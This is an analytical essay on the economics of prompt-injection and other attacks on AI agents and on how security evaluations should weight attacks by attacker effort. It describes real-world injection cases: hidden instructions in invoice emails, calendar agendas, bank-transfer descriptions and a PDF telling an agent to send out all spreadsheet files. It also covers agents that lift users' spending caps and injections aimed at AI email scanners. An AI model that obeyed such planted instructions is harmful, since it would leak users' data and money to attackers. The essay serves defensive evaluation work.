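The argument from ordinary crime is that attacks on agents will be low-effort because most attacks on people are. This is a reasonable guess where criminals' reasons for saving effort don't depend on who reads the message. Against any target, the least effort that works is the most profitable choice. But what works on an agent may be very different from what works on a person, and so may the effort an attacker needs to discover it.

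### What stays the same

Criminals who can still make money by deceiving people have little reason to learn a new method. *Notes from Underground*, a report on criminal forums by the email security company Proofpoint, suggests that this is why attackers have turned to AI systems less than many security leaders expected. Proofpoint calls this explanation speculation, but the economic models of crime would predict the same thing.

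Attackers who target AI systems often use methods that are older than those systems. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), attackers in early 2026 had made no breakthrough against the core security of leading models and instead tampered with the software around them. Some distributed fake add-ons for OpenClaw that ran hidden commands. OpenClaw is an AI agent with extensive access to its user's computer. A criminal group called TeamPCP spread password-stealing code through popular software projects, including one that connects programs to AI models. It then made money from the stolen credentials by partnering with ransomware and extortion gangs.

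Criminals' trade in AI follows a similar pattern. *AI-as-a-service* (Sandle, 2026) reports that this trade is shifting from building sophisticated AI towards sharing the tools, prompts and access that let criminals scale up existing kinds of fraud.

*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes an invoice fraud campaign that combined old and new methods. Sublime Security observed it on 22 October 2026. The emails went mostly to financial controllers and asked for about $88,000. The senders posed as the founders or chief executives of the recipients' own companies, added fake earlier replies, and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire. To a person, the emails would have looked like ordinary business email compromise (BEC). They also contained an instruction for any AI agent that read them, in white text one pixel high, using characters that don't display.

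Someone predicting this attack from past BEC cases would have correctly anticipated the pretext, the recipient and the route to the money, but not the hidden instruction.

### Reusing one attack on many agents

A pretext that fools one accountant may fail on the next, because people differ. Many users run the same model with the same standing instructions, so a text that works on one copy of an agent has a good chance of working on others. An attacker can therefore spread the cost of finding that text over all of them. The number of targets needed to break even is

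break-even targets = S / (p × G − c),

where S is the cost of the search, p is the success rate, G is the gain per success and c is the cost of each attempt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the search costs $50,000, the text succeeds 10% of the time, each success brings in $20 and each attempt costs one cent. The attacker earns $1.99 per attempt on average and breaks even at about 25,100 targets. A scammer who talks to every victim could never reach that many people, but a mass mailing easily could.

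The example assumes that the text works equally well everywhere and keeps working. The table shows what happens when it doesn't.

| Case | Search cost | Success rate | Break-even targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text works on every copy | $50,000 | 10% | 25,100 |
| An update forces a second search at half the cost | $75,000 | 10% | 37,700 |
| The text works on only a quarter of users' configurations | $50,000 | 2.5% | 102,000 |
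| Only one in ten texts found on a stand-in model works on the real agent | $500,000 | 10% | 251,000 |
| All three | $750,000 | 2.5% | 1,531,000 |

How well texts transfer depends on where the attacker practises. Texts found on a small open model have rarely worked on leading commercial ones, so one in ten is a generous estimate for an attacker who uses such a model, but it is too low for one who subscribes to the target product and practises on that. If the success rate is below 0.05%, the average gain from an attempt doesn't cover its one-cent cost, and the attack is unprofitable however many targets there are.

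Some agents do have that many users. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a test on a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. Even the highest figure in the table is less than 8% of that number. They sent a customer €0.02 with an injection in the transfer description. When the customer asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and could deliver a convincing phishing message.

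In practice, this attack would be harder to carry out. Not every customer uses the assistant, the sender needs each customer's account details, and the bank sees every transfer and would easily notice a million near-identical two-cent payments. Fixing the assistant would protect every customer at once, whereas a warning about a new scam has to reach people one by one. Identical copies of an assistant therefore help defenders too, and an attacker may be stopped before reaching every target. If the provider in the first example blocked the text after 10,000 attempts, the attacker would have earned $19,900 but lost $30,100 overall.

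Different products often have similar weaknesses too. Simon Willison's *The Summer of Johann* (2025) describes how the researcher Johann Rehberger reported a new problem almost every day in August 2025. The affected products, which included ChatGPT, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, all had well-known kinds of prompt injection flaw. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) covers a test by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale in which nine of ten leading models lifted spending caps that users had set. But the same text may not exploit a shared weakness in every product, so an attacker might have to search for a new one each time.

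### Rehearsal, speed and persuasion

An attacker with their own account on an agent can practise attacks on it in private, whereas a scammer targeting an accountant has no copy of the accountant to practise on, and a clumsy first call may put the real one on guard.

Some attackers already rehearse in other settings. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw them run AI agents alongside deliberately vulnerable test systems, apparently to make AI-written exploits more reliable before using them. This is level 4 effort, but these attackers were refining code to break into software, so the case is only indirect evidence that criminals will refine texts against agents.

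Agents may also act when no person is present to hesitate or phone a colleague. Criminals have long sent calendar invitations with links to fake login pages, but the recipient had to click. In an example from Proofpoint, the invitation appeared in the victim's calendar even though the victim had not accepted it. An agent that summarized the calendar would read instructions in the meeting agenda telling it to upload data to the attacker and then delete the prompt.

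Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes an attacker who hijacked a developer's session with an AI coding assistant at a software company. The assistant recommended a package that the attacker had poisoned. After the developer's machine installed it, the attacker stole access tokens and released a self-copying program that spread across about 100 of the company's code repositories. That program was ordinary malicious software, so the assistant's role accounts more for how the attack started than for how fast it spread.

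Agents may respond to different persuasion tactics than people do. Urgency and authority are common in scams on people, but they tended to make inbox assistants more cautious. Agents can also obey text that a person would never see. Past fraud therefore predicts what attackers will want from agents better than it predicts how they will word their requests.

### Cheaper tailoring and testing

AI changes how much work attacks take, whether the target is a person or an agent. Herley's case against targeted attacks rests on the assumption that researching the thousandth victim takes as long as researching the first. Google Threat Intelligence Group found attackers asking language models to map the finance, security and human resources departments of large companies, along with the companies' outside partners, which could help them write convincing phishing emails to particular employees. One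 attacker tried to identify the model of computer that a high-value target used, and asked for photographs of the person with it. A text at level 2 may now take hardly more work than one at level 1.

Testing exploits also takes less effort now. The North Korean group APT45 used thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and check whether exploits worked. Google's analysts think this would be impractical without AI.

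By November 2026 attackers had automated the whole process. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that Google's analysts named exploit_agent. It compares the code of widely used software before and after each security fix, works out which flaw the fix removed, writes an exploit and runs it against systems that haven't installed the fix. Google believes this was the first attack in which AI carried out every stage without a person. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education.

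With hardly any human work, one automated system can produce a working intrusion, but another can produce useless code. After the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most didn't work, and AI had probably written them.

This makes it harder to infer that someone spent time on research because an email mentions the recipient's current projects. Investigators could once infer that with some confidence, but now the sender may only have used a language model. The four effort levels still describe how an attack uses information about its target, but they are becoming a less reliable measure of the hours of work behind it.

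Some attackers don't pay for the computing either. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a hacking tool for sale on criminal forums that runs on stolen keys to AI services, so the keys' owners get the bill. Google's analysts also found attackers automatically opening premium AI accounts and immediately cancelling them, and pooling accounts to share costs.

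If cheaper labour and computing cut the cost of the search in the earlier example from $50,000 to $500, the attacker would break even at about 250 targets. With all three complications, the break-even point would fall from about 1.5 million targets to 15,300. A $500 search is plausible, since Hofer and colleagues' language-model search took well under an hour per task on average against a small open model. Searching for a text that works on a leading model across many tasks would cost more.

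Sources differ on how many criminals benefit from AI. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, says in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* that all attackers use it in some capacity and that it has helped their operations. Sophos, a security company that monitors criminal forums, finds that only a limited number use generative AI for social engineering. Both can be right if, as Google's analysts say, attackers mostly use language models as other people do, for research and troubleshooting. Using a chatbot to fix code, for example, doesn't make a scam more convincing.

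### When defences change

The mix of attacks that investigators see depends on the defences at the time. Many email companies, for example, now use language models to screen messages. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a fake Booking.com invoice, sent in September 2025, with hidden text instructing the model to classify the email as "benign". By June 2026, almost all the prompt injection that Sublime Security was seeing in real attacks was meant to trick AI security tools, according to *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026). Sublime sells email security, so it would see more of these attempts than of attacks on web agents, for instance. Even so, phishing records from before AI filters would have been little help in predicting these attempts.

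A method can also spread from research into mass fraud. Microsoft (2026) found a high-volume phishing campaign that used invisible characters, a trick that prompt injection researchers had already made popular, so the phishers only had to copy it. The researchers used the characters to hide instructions from people, while the phishers put them inside words such as "funding" so that filters wouldn't recognize the words. Microsoft's detections rose sharply from 9 February 2026 and stayed high on weekdays for about three months.

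Training agents to resist simple attacks removes the reason to use them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 95 of every 100 attacks on an agent are simple and succeed 10% of the time, while five are refined and succeed half the time, for a total of 12 successes. The developer then trains the agent until simple attacks never work. If the mix of attacks stayed the same, successes would fall to 2.5 per 100 attacks. But the people behind the 95 simple attacks now earn nothing from them. If one in five switches to a refined attack and the others give up, there will be 24 refined attacks and 12 successes, as many as before.

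The lower forecast is correct if no attackers switch, and whether they switch depends on what a refined text costs and whether easier targets remain. Plain phishing is still common after years of email filtering, because a mass mailing costs almost nothing and some recipients have weak protection. Simple attacks on agents could persist for the same reason, especially if attackers can't tell which agent will read a message. The past mix is therefore likely to predict attacks on agents as a whole better than attacks on one agent whose developer has just trained it on the known attacks.

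### Tools on sale and attacks seen

By summer 2026, criminals were selling tools for attacking agents. Proofpoint found subscriptions from about $150 a month for programs that generate injections in emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. One tool hides white text on a white background. Another takes a harmless-looking non-disclosure agreement and adds a command to "stop everything and send all XLSX files" to an address. The file passed a scan by many antivirus programs because the command was its only malicious content. Sellers also plan to put instructions in online advertisements, for example in an image's text description.

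Renting a tool is much cheaper than paying for a search. If the tool's texts worked as well as the one in the break-even example, a subscriber would recover the monthly fee with about 75 targets. At a success rate of 0.1%, the subscriber would need 15,000. The lower rate is more realistic against a well-trained agent, since the texts Proofpoint reproduces are plain commands. Proofpoint calls the methods experimental and doubts that an agent would even process the command in the PDF, because of where the seller put it.

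Advertisements are also weak evidence of what a product can do. In February 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that an underground AI service advertised as its sellers' own model actually ran on commercial models. Sophos has seen more job offers for AI specialists, including prompt engineers, since January 2026, which suggests demand for the skill but doesn't show how employers used it.

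Reports of actual attacks are stronger evidence. They include the invoice emails, the attempts to trick filters, and numerous incidents Mandiant responded to that were linked to TeamPCP, the group that tampered with software projects. TeamPCP used more than half a dozen methods to exploit AI tools and open-source software, including prompt injection against coding assistants and AI security scanners. The group was seeking profit and used injection in a working criminal operation, so such attacks are no longer confined to researchers and pranksters. But the injections may not have worked, and the group also had conventional ways to steal credentials.

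### Under way or only forecast

Attackers are already using AI to save labour, and the change has been fast. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns cyber attackers are moving to agentic AI*, reports that one group took over a cloud system and then planned, built and ran a mass password-stealing campaign in less than six hours. In that September report, Google still described the shift as incremental and had seen no fully autonomous attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers. Two months later it reported exploit_agent, which works from published fixes and so attacks flaws the makers already know about, but needs no one to direct it.

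Attacks that exploit unknown flaws have also become more common. Otto reports that Google counted 22 such flaws in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. AI is a plausible cause, though better detection would raise the count too.

All of this is evidence about criminals using AI, not about criminals attacking agents. Attacks on agents are at an earlier stage. Criminals already use injections against filters and coding tools, but large-scale fraud against people's personal or office agents is still mostly a forecast. Google based its forecast on the 32% rise in malicious web injections. It also reasoned that agents are more valuable targets now that they can carry out harmful actions more reliably, and that automation makes attacks cheaper. Proofpoint expects more attackers to join in as people use more AI applications. Both companies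 sell security products, but their reasoning doesn't depend on that, and both say that what they have seen so far is experimental or unsophisticated.

There is even less evidence of optimized attacks on agents. The sellers Proofpoint described are doing a little trial and error to find which hiding places work, but their commands look much like the ones people have been copying onto web pages for years. Attackers will therefore probably put little effort into most attempts on agents in the near future. This is much less certain for an agent that has millions of users and can make payments, because a single refined text could earn enough to justify the effort before the provider found it.

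## Whether evaluations should weight attacks by frequency

Even if most attacks on agents turn out to take little effort, the argument from ordinary crime needs two more premises: that an evaluation should estimate the harm to expect in use, and that the most common attacks will cause most of that harm. The second premise is easier to check because it is a question of arithmetic.

### Two agents compared

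Split by effort level, the expected loss from attacks on an agent is

L = n₁p₁h₁ + n₂p₂h₂ + n₃p₃h₃ + n₄p₄h₄,

where n, p and h are the number of attempts, the chance of success and the average harm per success at each level.

Some researchers already define risk this way. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test of whether models keep to their safety rules under attack, treats risk as the likelihood of a harmful outcome combined with its severity. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on agents and their tools, proposes measuring the expected monetary loss from an attacker who follows a given policy. That measure includes only what the attacker adds to the operator's bill for computing, storage, data transfer and calls to other services, so it leaves out stolen money.

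The table applies the formula to two agents, with invented numbers throughout.

| Level | Attempts | Harm per success | A's failure rate | B's failure rate | A's loss | B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 970,000 | $200 | 0.01% | 0.1% | $0.02 million | $0.19 million |
| 2 | 25,000 | $20,000 | 1% | 0.5% | $5.00 million | $2.50 million |
| 3 | 4,900 | $10,000 | 10% | 5% | $4.90 million | $2.45 million |
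| 4 | 100 | $100,000 | 50% | 90% | $5.00 million | $9.00 million |
| All | 1,000,000 | | 887 successes | 1,430 successes | $14.9 million | $14.1 million |

Which agent looks safer depends on the measure:

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Safer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes as a share of all attempts | 0.089% | 0.143% | A |
| Average of the four levels' success rates | 15.3% | 23.9% | A |
| Worst case (highest success rate at any level) | 50% | 90% | A |
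| Expected loss | $14.9 million | $14.1 million | B |

A score that weights attacks only by frequency favours A, mainly because B lets through ten times as many mass-sent texts. But each text that gets through costs only $200. Level 1 accounts for 97% of attempts but 1.4% of B's losses, while level 4 accounts for one attempt in 10,000 and 64% of B's losses.

Levels 1 and 2 together make up 99.5% of attempts but cause only 34% of A's losses and 19% of B's, so the most common attacks don't necessarily cause most of the harm. The same is true in the FBI's fraud data, where live conversation accounts for at least 60% of reported losses.

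### How far the ranking depends on guesses

A supporter of frequency weights could accept this and use expected loss instead. The trouble is that the result then depends on numbers that nobody knows well. Changing one assumption at a time can reverse the ranking:

| Change | A's loss | B's loss | Lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $14.9 million | $14.1 million | B |
| Twice as many level 4 attempts | $19.9 million | $23.1 million | A |
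| Twice as many level 3 attempts | $19.8 million | $16.6 million | B |
| Ten times as many level 1 attempts | $15.1 million | $15.9 million | A |
| Level 2 harm of $10,000 instead of $20,000 | $12.4 million | $12.9 million | A |

B loses its advantage if level 4 attempts rise from 100 to about 119 per million. A buyer would therefore need to know the frequency of level 4 attempts, the rarest kind, to within a fifth, but crime records contain no figure for it.

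Sampling error in the benchmark matters too. If A fails 50 out of 100 level 4 tests, its true failure rate could be from about 40% to 60%. If that rate were 42%, A would have the lower expected loss.

The number of attempts can also depend on the agent. Suppose each level 4 attempt costs the attacker $60,000, and the attacker gains whatever the victim loses. An attempt then brings in an average of $50,000 against A and $90,000 against B, so a profit-seeking attacker will make level 4 attempts only against B. Without level 4 attacks, A's losses fall to $9.9 million, well below B's. An evaluation with fixed weights misses this effect because it applies the same attack frequencies to both agents.

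A spending limit reduces losses and makes it easier to choose between agents, because the choice depends less on how common rare attacks are. If no single attack can cost more than $1,000, expected losses fall to about $0.81 million for A and $0.65 million for B. B then keeps its advantage until level 4 attempts reach about 490 per million.

### The case for realistic attackers

Justin Gilmer, Ian Goodfellow and three colleagues made an influential case for realistic threat models in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They criticized image-classifier research in which the attacker could make only small changes to a randomly chosen picture. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make their changes undetectable, and found no compelling example.

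Researchers often justified the small-change rule with the example of an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking the sign over is much easier, requires no knowledge of machine learning and works every time.

They also showed that a defence can pass a hard test and fail an easy one. The best defence at the time for a standard set of handwritten digits had survived many attacks that stayed within the usual limit on changes to the image. When they ignored the limit and altered the background while leaving the digit readable, the attack succeeded every time. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also worked, with a median of six tries and no access to the model's internals. Testing an agent only at level 4 is therefore risky, because one that resists one kind of refined attack may still fail against a crude attack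 of another kind.

Gilmer and colleagues ask anyone who proposes a defence to state what inputs they expect the system to receive and how much each kind of error matters. Their example is a classifier trained to resist attacks, which makes more mistakes on ordinary images than an undefended one. The trained classifier is the better choice only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time.

Suppose a defence adds c errors per ordinary input and prevents g errors per attack. If all errors matter equally, the defence is worth using when attacks make up more than c / (c + g) of inputs. A threshold of 7.1% means the defence prevents about 13 times as many errors per attack as it adds per ordinary input.

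The drawback of a defence for agents is often that the agent refuses legitimate work. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls a defence impractical if it stops 95% of attacks but wrongly flags 40% of legitimate actions, and notes that most published evaluations don't report false alarms. If one action in 10,000 results from an attack, such a defence would raise about 4,200 false alarms for every attack it stopped. A developer therefore needs some idea of how common attacks are compared with ordinary use, even if the evaluation weights every kind of attack equally.

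Goodfellow disagreed with the other authors on part of this in the same paper. Standard test sets don't necessarily resemble real use, and for security it also matters whether an error is easy to find, easy to repeat and common to many models. Goodfellow thinks it is usually too optimistic to assume attackers are never present, and too pessimistic to assume they always are.

None of the papers proposes ignoring strong attackers, but they argue that work on attackers with full access to a model should not displace defences against simple attacks that are likely to happen. A system that can't withstand simple attacks won't withstand a skilled attacker with the same options.

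Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, examined deployed systems with millions of users and similarly found that unsophisticated attacks were more likely than the ones academics usually studied, and just as hard to stop. But they criticized the assumption in fixed benchmarks that attackers' abilities never change. Their own attacks seldom worked the first time, even with full knowledge of the system, so they suggested cutting off anyone who submits several suspicious inputs. The aim is to make attacking take far more resources than defending.

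### The case for attacks adapted to the defence

Other researchers think a defence must be tested against attacks designed to defeat it. This was the main issue in a dispute over Sabre, a defence that filters noise out of images and sound before a classifier processes them. Its developers reported that it cut the success rate of the best attacks on a standard image set from 29% to 11%, and a leading security conference accepted their paper.

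In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) changed one line of Sabre's evaluation code, and the attacks then succeeded every time. Sabre's developers released three revised versions, and Carlini defeated each with another small edit, reducing the defended model's accuracy on that image set to 4% or less.

Sabre's developers replied that attacks designed specifically against their defence were outside the scope of their paper. They had used "adaptive attacks" to mean choosing the most suitable existing attack for each input. According to Carlini, they also said in private that they intended Sabre to resist only the attacks in the paper. Carlini answers that any published defence will attract scrutiny, and that hundreds of earlier papers describe defences that resist fixed attacks.

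This is consistent with the call for realistic attackers. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish reactive defences, which respond to attacks already in use, from proactive ones, which have to anticipate new attacks. They praise a spam filter designed to catch deliberately misspelled words, although they don't expect it to stop every attack. Sabre's developers could have presented it as a defence against a list of known attacks, but their paper described it as nearly as robust against adaptive attacks as against weak ones.

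The dispute also shows that a level 4 test can be weak. The original tests of Sabre did use gradients, but an error in the code replaced them with much less useful ones, so the search had little to guide it. One sign of the error was that, on a set of speech recordings, the defended model was right about 95% of the time under some of the attacks but 84% of the time without an attack.

Gilmer and colleagues describe a related warning sign they call hardness inversion, where a defence appears to do better against a stronger attacker, even though a stronger attacker can always copy a weaker one. For example, adding blunt commands to a scam made Claude Opus 4.6 harder to fool, but an attacker who noticed this would leave the commands out. A fair level 4 test should therefore let the attacker use any simpler attack that works better.

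*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* reports that most evaluations of agents test a fixed attack strategy. These evaluations therefore don't meet this standard.

### Rare disasters

Past frequencies provide little information about disasters that haven't happened yet. Suppose that one attempt in ten million causes a loss of $200 million. This adds an average of $20 million in losses per million attempts, more than either agent's losses from all four levels combined. But there is about a 90% chance that a record of a million attempts would include no such case.

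*OmniSafeBench-MM* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on models that process both images and text, is designed to identify rare, high-impact events, which overall safety scores often obscure. It rates the severity of potential harm from 1 to 10, separately from whether the model complied.

Expected loss can include rare disasters if someone can estimate their probability. But a certain loss of $20 has the same expected loss as a one-in-ten-million chance of losing $200 million, although only the larger loss could bankrupt a company. An operator that couldn't survive losing $200 million has good reason to give that risk extra weight.

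Taken too far, this argument could justify testing for anything, since one can always imagine a worse disaster. The agent's permissions limit which disasters are worth testing for. If an agent can spend at most $500 a day and can't read confidential files, its operator has much less need to test for catastrophic losses than a bank does.

### Limited budgets and saturated tests

A level's weight in the final score is separate from how many tests it needs, even though the cost of testing seems to be a reason to concentrate on common attacks. A level 4 search may need hundreds of queries where a fixed text needs one.

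Suppose that every test costs the same and the tester wants the most precise estimate of total losses. A standard result in statistics is to divide the tests between levels in proportion to

n × h × √(p(1 − p)).

For agent A, this assigns about 3% of the tests to level 1, 70% to level 2, 21% to level 3 and 7% to level 4. Level 1 gets few tests because its attacks cause little harm and nearly always fail. If a level 4 test costs 100 times as much as the others, the ideal ratio of level 4 tests to other tests falls to a tenth of its previous value. The tester has to guess the success rates beforehand, perhaps from a small pilot.

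Frequency weights also make it harder to tell agents apart. With these weights, A resists 99.91% of attacks and B resists 99.86%, so both look nearly perfect, although B is nearly twice as likely to fail at level 4. When every agent passes a test, developers tend to drop it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) no longer includes two older prompt injection tests because recent models had saturated them.

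An easy test is still worth keeping because it takes few resources to run and can reveal that an update has reintroduced an old weakness. Low-effort attacks can also still succeed, as when scam websites with fixed text got some recent agents to pay. If every agent passes a set of old phishing emails, it is better to collect newer attacks at the same level of effort than to drop the test.

### Different decisions need different measures

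| Decision | Most useful measure | Are attack frequencies needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating losses in use | Expected loss, given as a range | Yes |
| Choosing between agents | Success rate at each effort level | Only if neither agent is better at every level |
| Finding flaws | The different kinds of attack that work | No |
| Approving high-stakes access | Worst-case success within a set number of tries, and the largest possible loss | Not for the pass mark |

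Evaluations should estimate harm in use when they are for an insurer or a company setting money aside for refunds. Both need attack frequencies, even uncertain ones, and should work with a range of estimates.

A buyer may not need attack frequencies to choose between two agents. If one agent has a lower failure rate at every level of attacker effort and other conditions are the same, its expected loss is lower whatever the weights. Frequencies affect the choice only when each agent does better at some levels, as with A and B.

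An engineer looking for flaws can at first ignore how common an attack is, because a rare attack may reveal a weakness that an easier one could also exploit.

Before a bank lets an agent make payments without confirmation, it should decide how high a success rate it will accept at level 4 and how many tries the attacker gets. Otherwise, it is easy to explain away a bad result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's biological risk tests, saying that it should be clear what score would have crossed the next threshold. The bank should also expect the new permission to attract attackers willing to work harder.

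The cost of breaking a system can be useful for several of these decisions. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend, on average, to find a reusable jailbreak, meaning one that works on at least a set share of the harmful requests in one subject area. The estimate is roughly

cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried before success × attempts per candidate.

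A similar figure for agents would help an operator judge whether an attack could be profitable. But the price per attempt covers only model use, so the estimate leaves out the attacker's time.

### What developers report

Developers' published results are better evidence of how agents hold up against persistent attackers than of likely losses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives results on a Gray Swan benchmark with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, helped create the benchmark. The chance that at least one attack succeeds against Fable 5.1 is 0.1% with one try, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15.

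The average combines settings with very different success rates. Within 15 tries, attacks succeeded 4.1% of the time when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, 0.3% of the time in coding, and 0.0% of the time in other tool use.

OpenAI reports that the success rate within 15 tries on a nearly identical set of 1,810 attacks was 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures for Astra and Fable 5.1 are not directly comparable because the safeguards differed. Astra had its safeguards switched on, while Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had no protection specific to prompt injection, though its general safety filters sent 23% of the test runs to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

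Each try in this benchmark uses an attack from a saved collection. Contestants refined these attacks against other models. Anthropic leaves out results for any model used in the contests, since attacks tailored to a model would make it look worse than the rest. The 15 tries therefore represent an attacker who keeps trying ready-made texts.

OpenAI also tests its models with GPT-Red, a model it trained to carry out attacks. Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect prompt injections, up from 96.23% for the earlier model. These rates are averages across queries. If every query had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would have a 19% chance of succeeding against Astra at least once in 100 queries. For jailbreaks, OpenAI uses a stricter measure, which a model passes only if it resists every one of a given number of attempts.

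The number of tries can matter even more than this. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, an older model from February 2026, in a constrained coding test. When the model used a graphical interface with extended thinking and no safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% within 200. Safeguards lowered the rate within 200 attempts only to 57.1%.

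Both companies report these results as success rates and don't estimate how often such attacks occur or how much they would cost. OpenAI warns that its results on deliberately difficult jailbreaks don't represent ordinary traffic. An average over scenarios also has weights, even if nobody chose them to match real attacks. OpenAI's Gray Swan result counts every scenario equally, so the weight given to data theft or unauthorized payments depends on how many scenarios involve each.

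### Reporting results by effort level

A more useful report would give an agent's success rate at each of the four effort levels, with separate figures for naturalistic and machine-directed attacks. It would put the weights in a separate table, so that a bank and a small shop could apply their own estimates of attacks and losses to the same test results.

Saved attacks need two labels, one for the effort of finding them and one for the effort of reusing them. For each level 4 result, evaluators should also report how many tries the attacker had, how much the attacker knew about the system, and whether the attacker searched for attacks by testing them on the agent itself.

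Developers would also have to agree on what counts as a successful attack. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) finds that attack success rate is the most common measure but that papers define success differently. Some count a malicious record that enters the agent's memory, whether or not the agent acts on it. Others count an attack as successful if any of several versions works. The survey recommends defining success, stating each rate's denominator, and reporting how much useful work the agent completes under the same attack.

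Evaluations should report losses too. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026), which introduced the SEA scam tests, points out that a pass-or-fail score treats a loss of ¥50 the same as one of ¥40,000. It therefore reports money lost separately from leaked information, and gives passwords and other credentials more weight than personal details. Multimodal-SEA (He et al.) does the same.

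Buyers may still want a single score, especially when comparing many agents. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) warns that a combined score can hide what each factor contributes. It recommends separate figures for how fully the model complied, how severe the harm could be, what resources the attack required and how much the result depends on the test's settings. It also suggests plotting successful attacks against the number of repeated requests, which would distinguish an agent that rarely fails on a single try from one that withstands persistent attackers.

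A developer that does publish a combined score should calculate it with several sets of weights. One set could follow recent crime data, another could assume more level 4 attacks, and a third could allow for under-reporting. If the ranking stays the same under all of them, buyers can rely on it without knowing the true frequencies. If the ranking changes, the developer can publish the point where it changes. For A and B, that point is about 119 level 4 attempts per million. A buyer may be able to judge whether the real number is likely to be higher or lower than that, even without an exact estimate.
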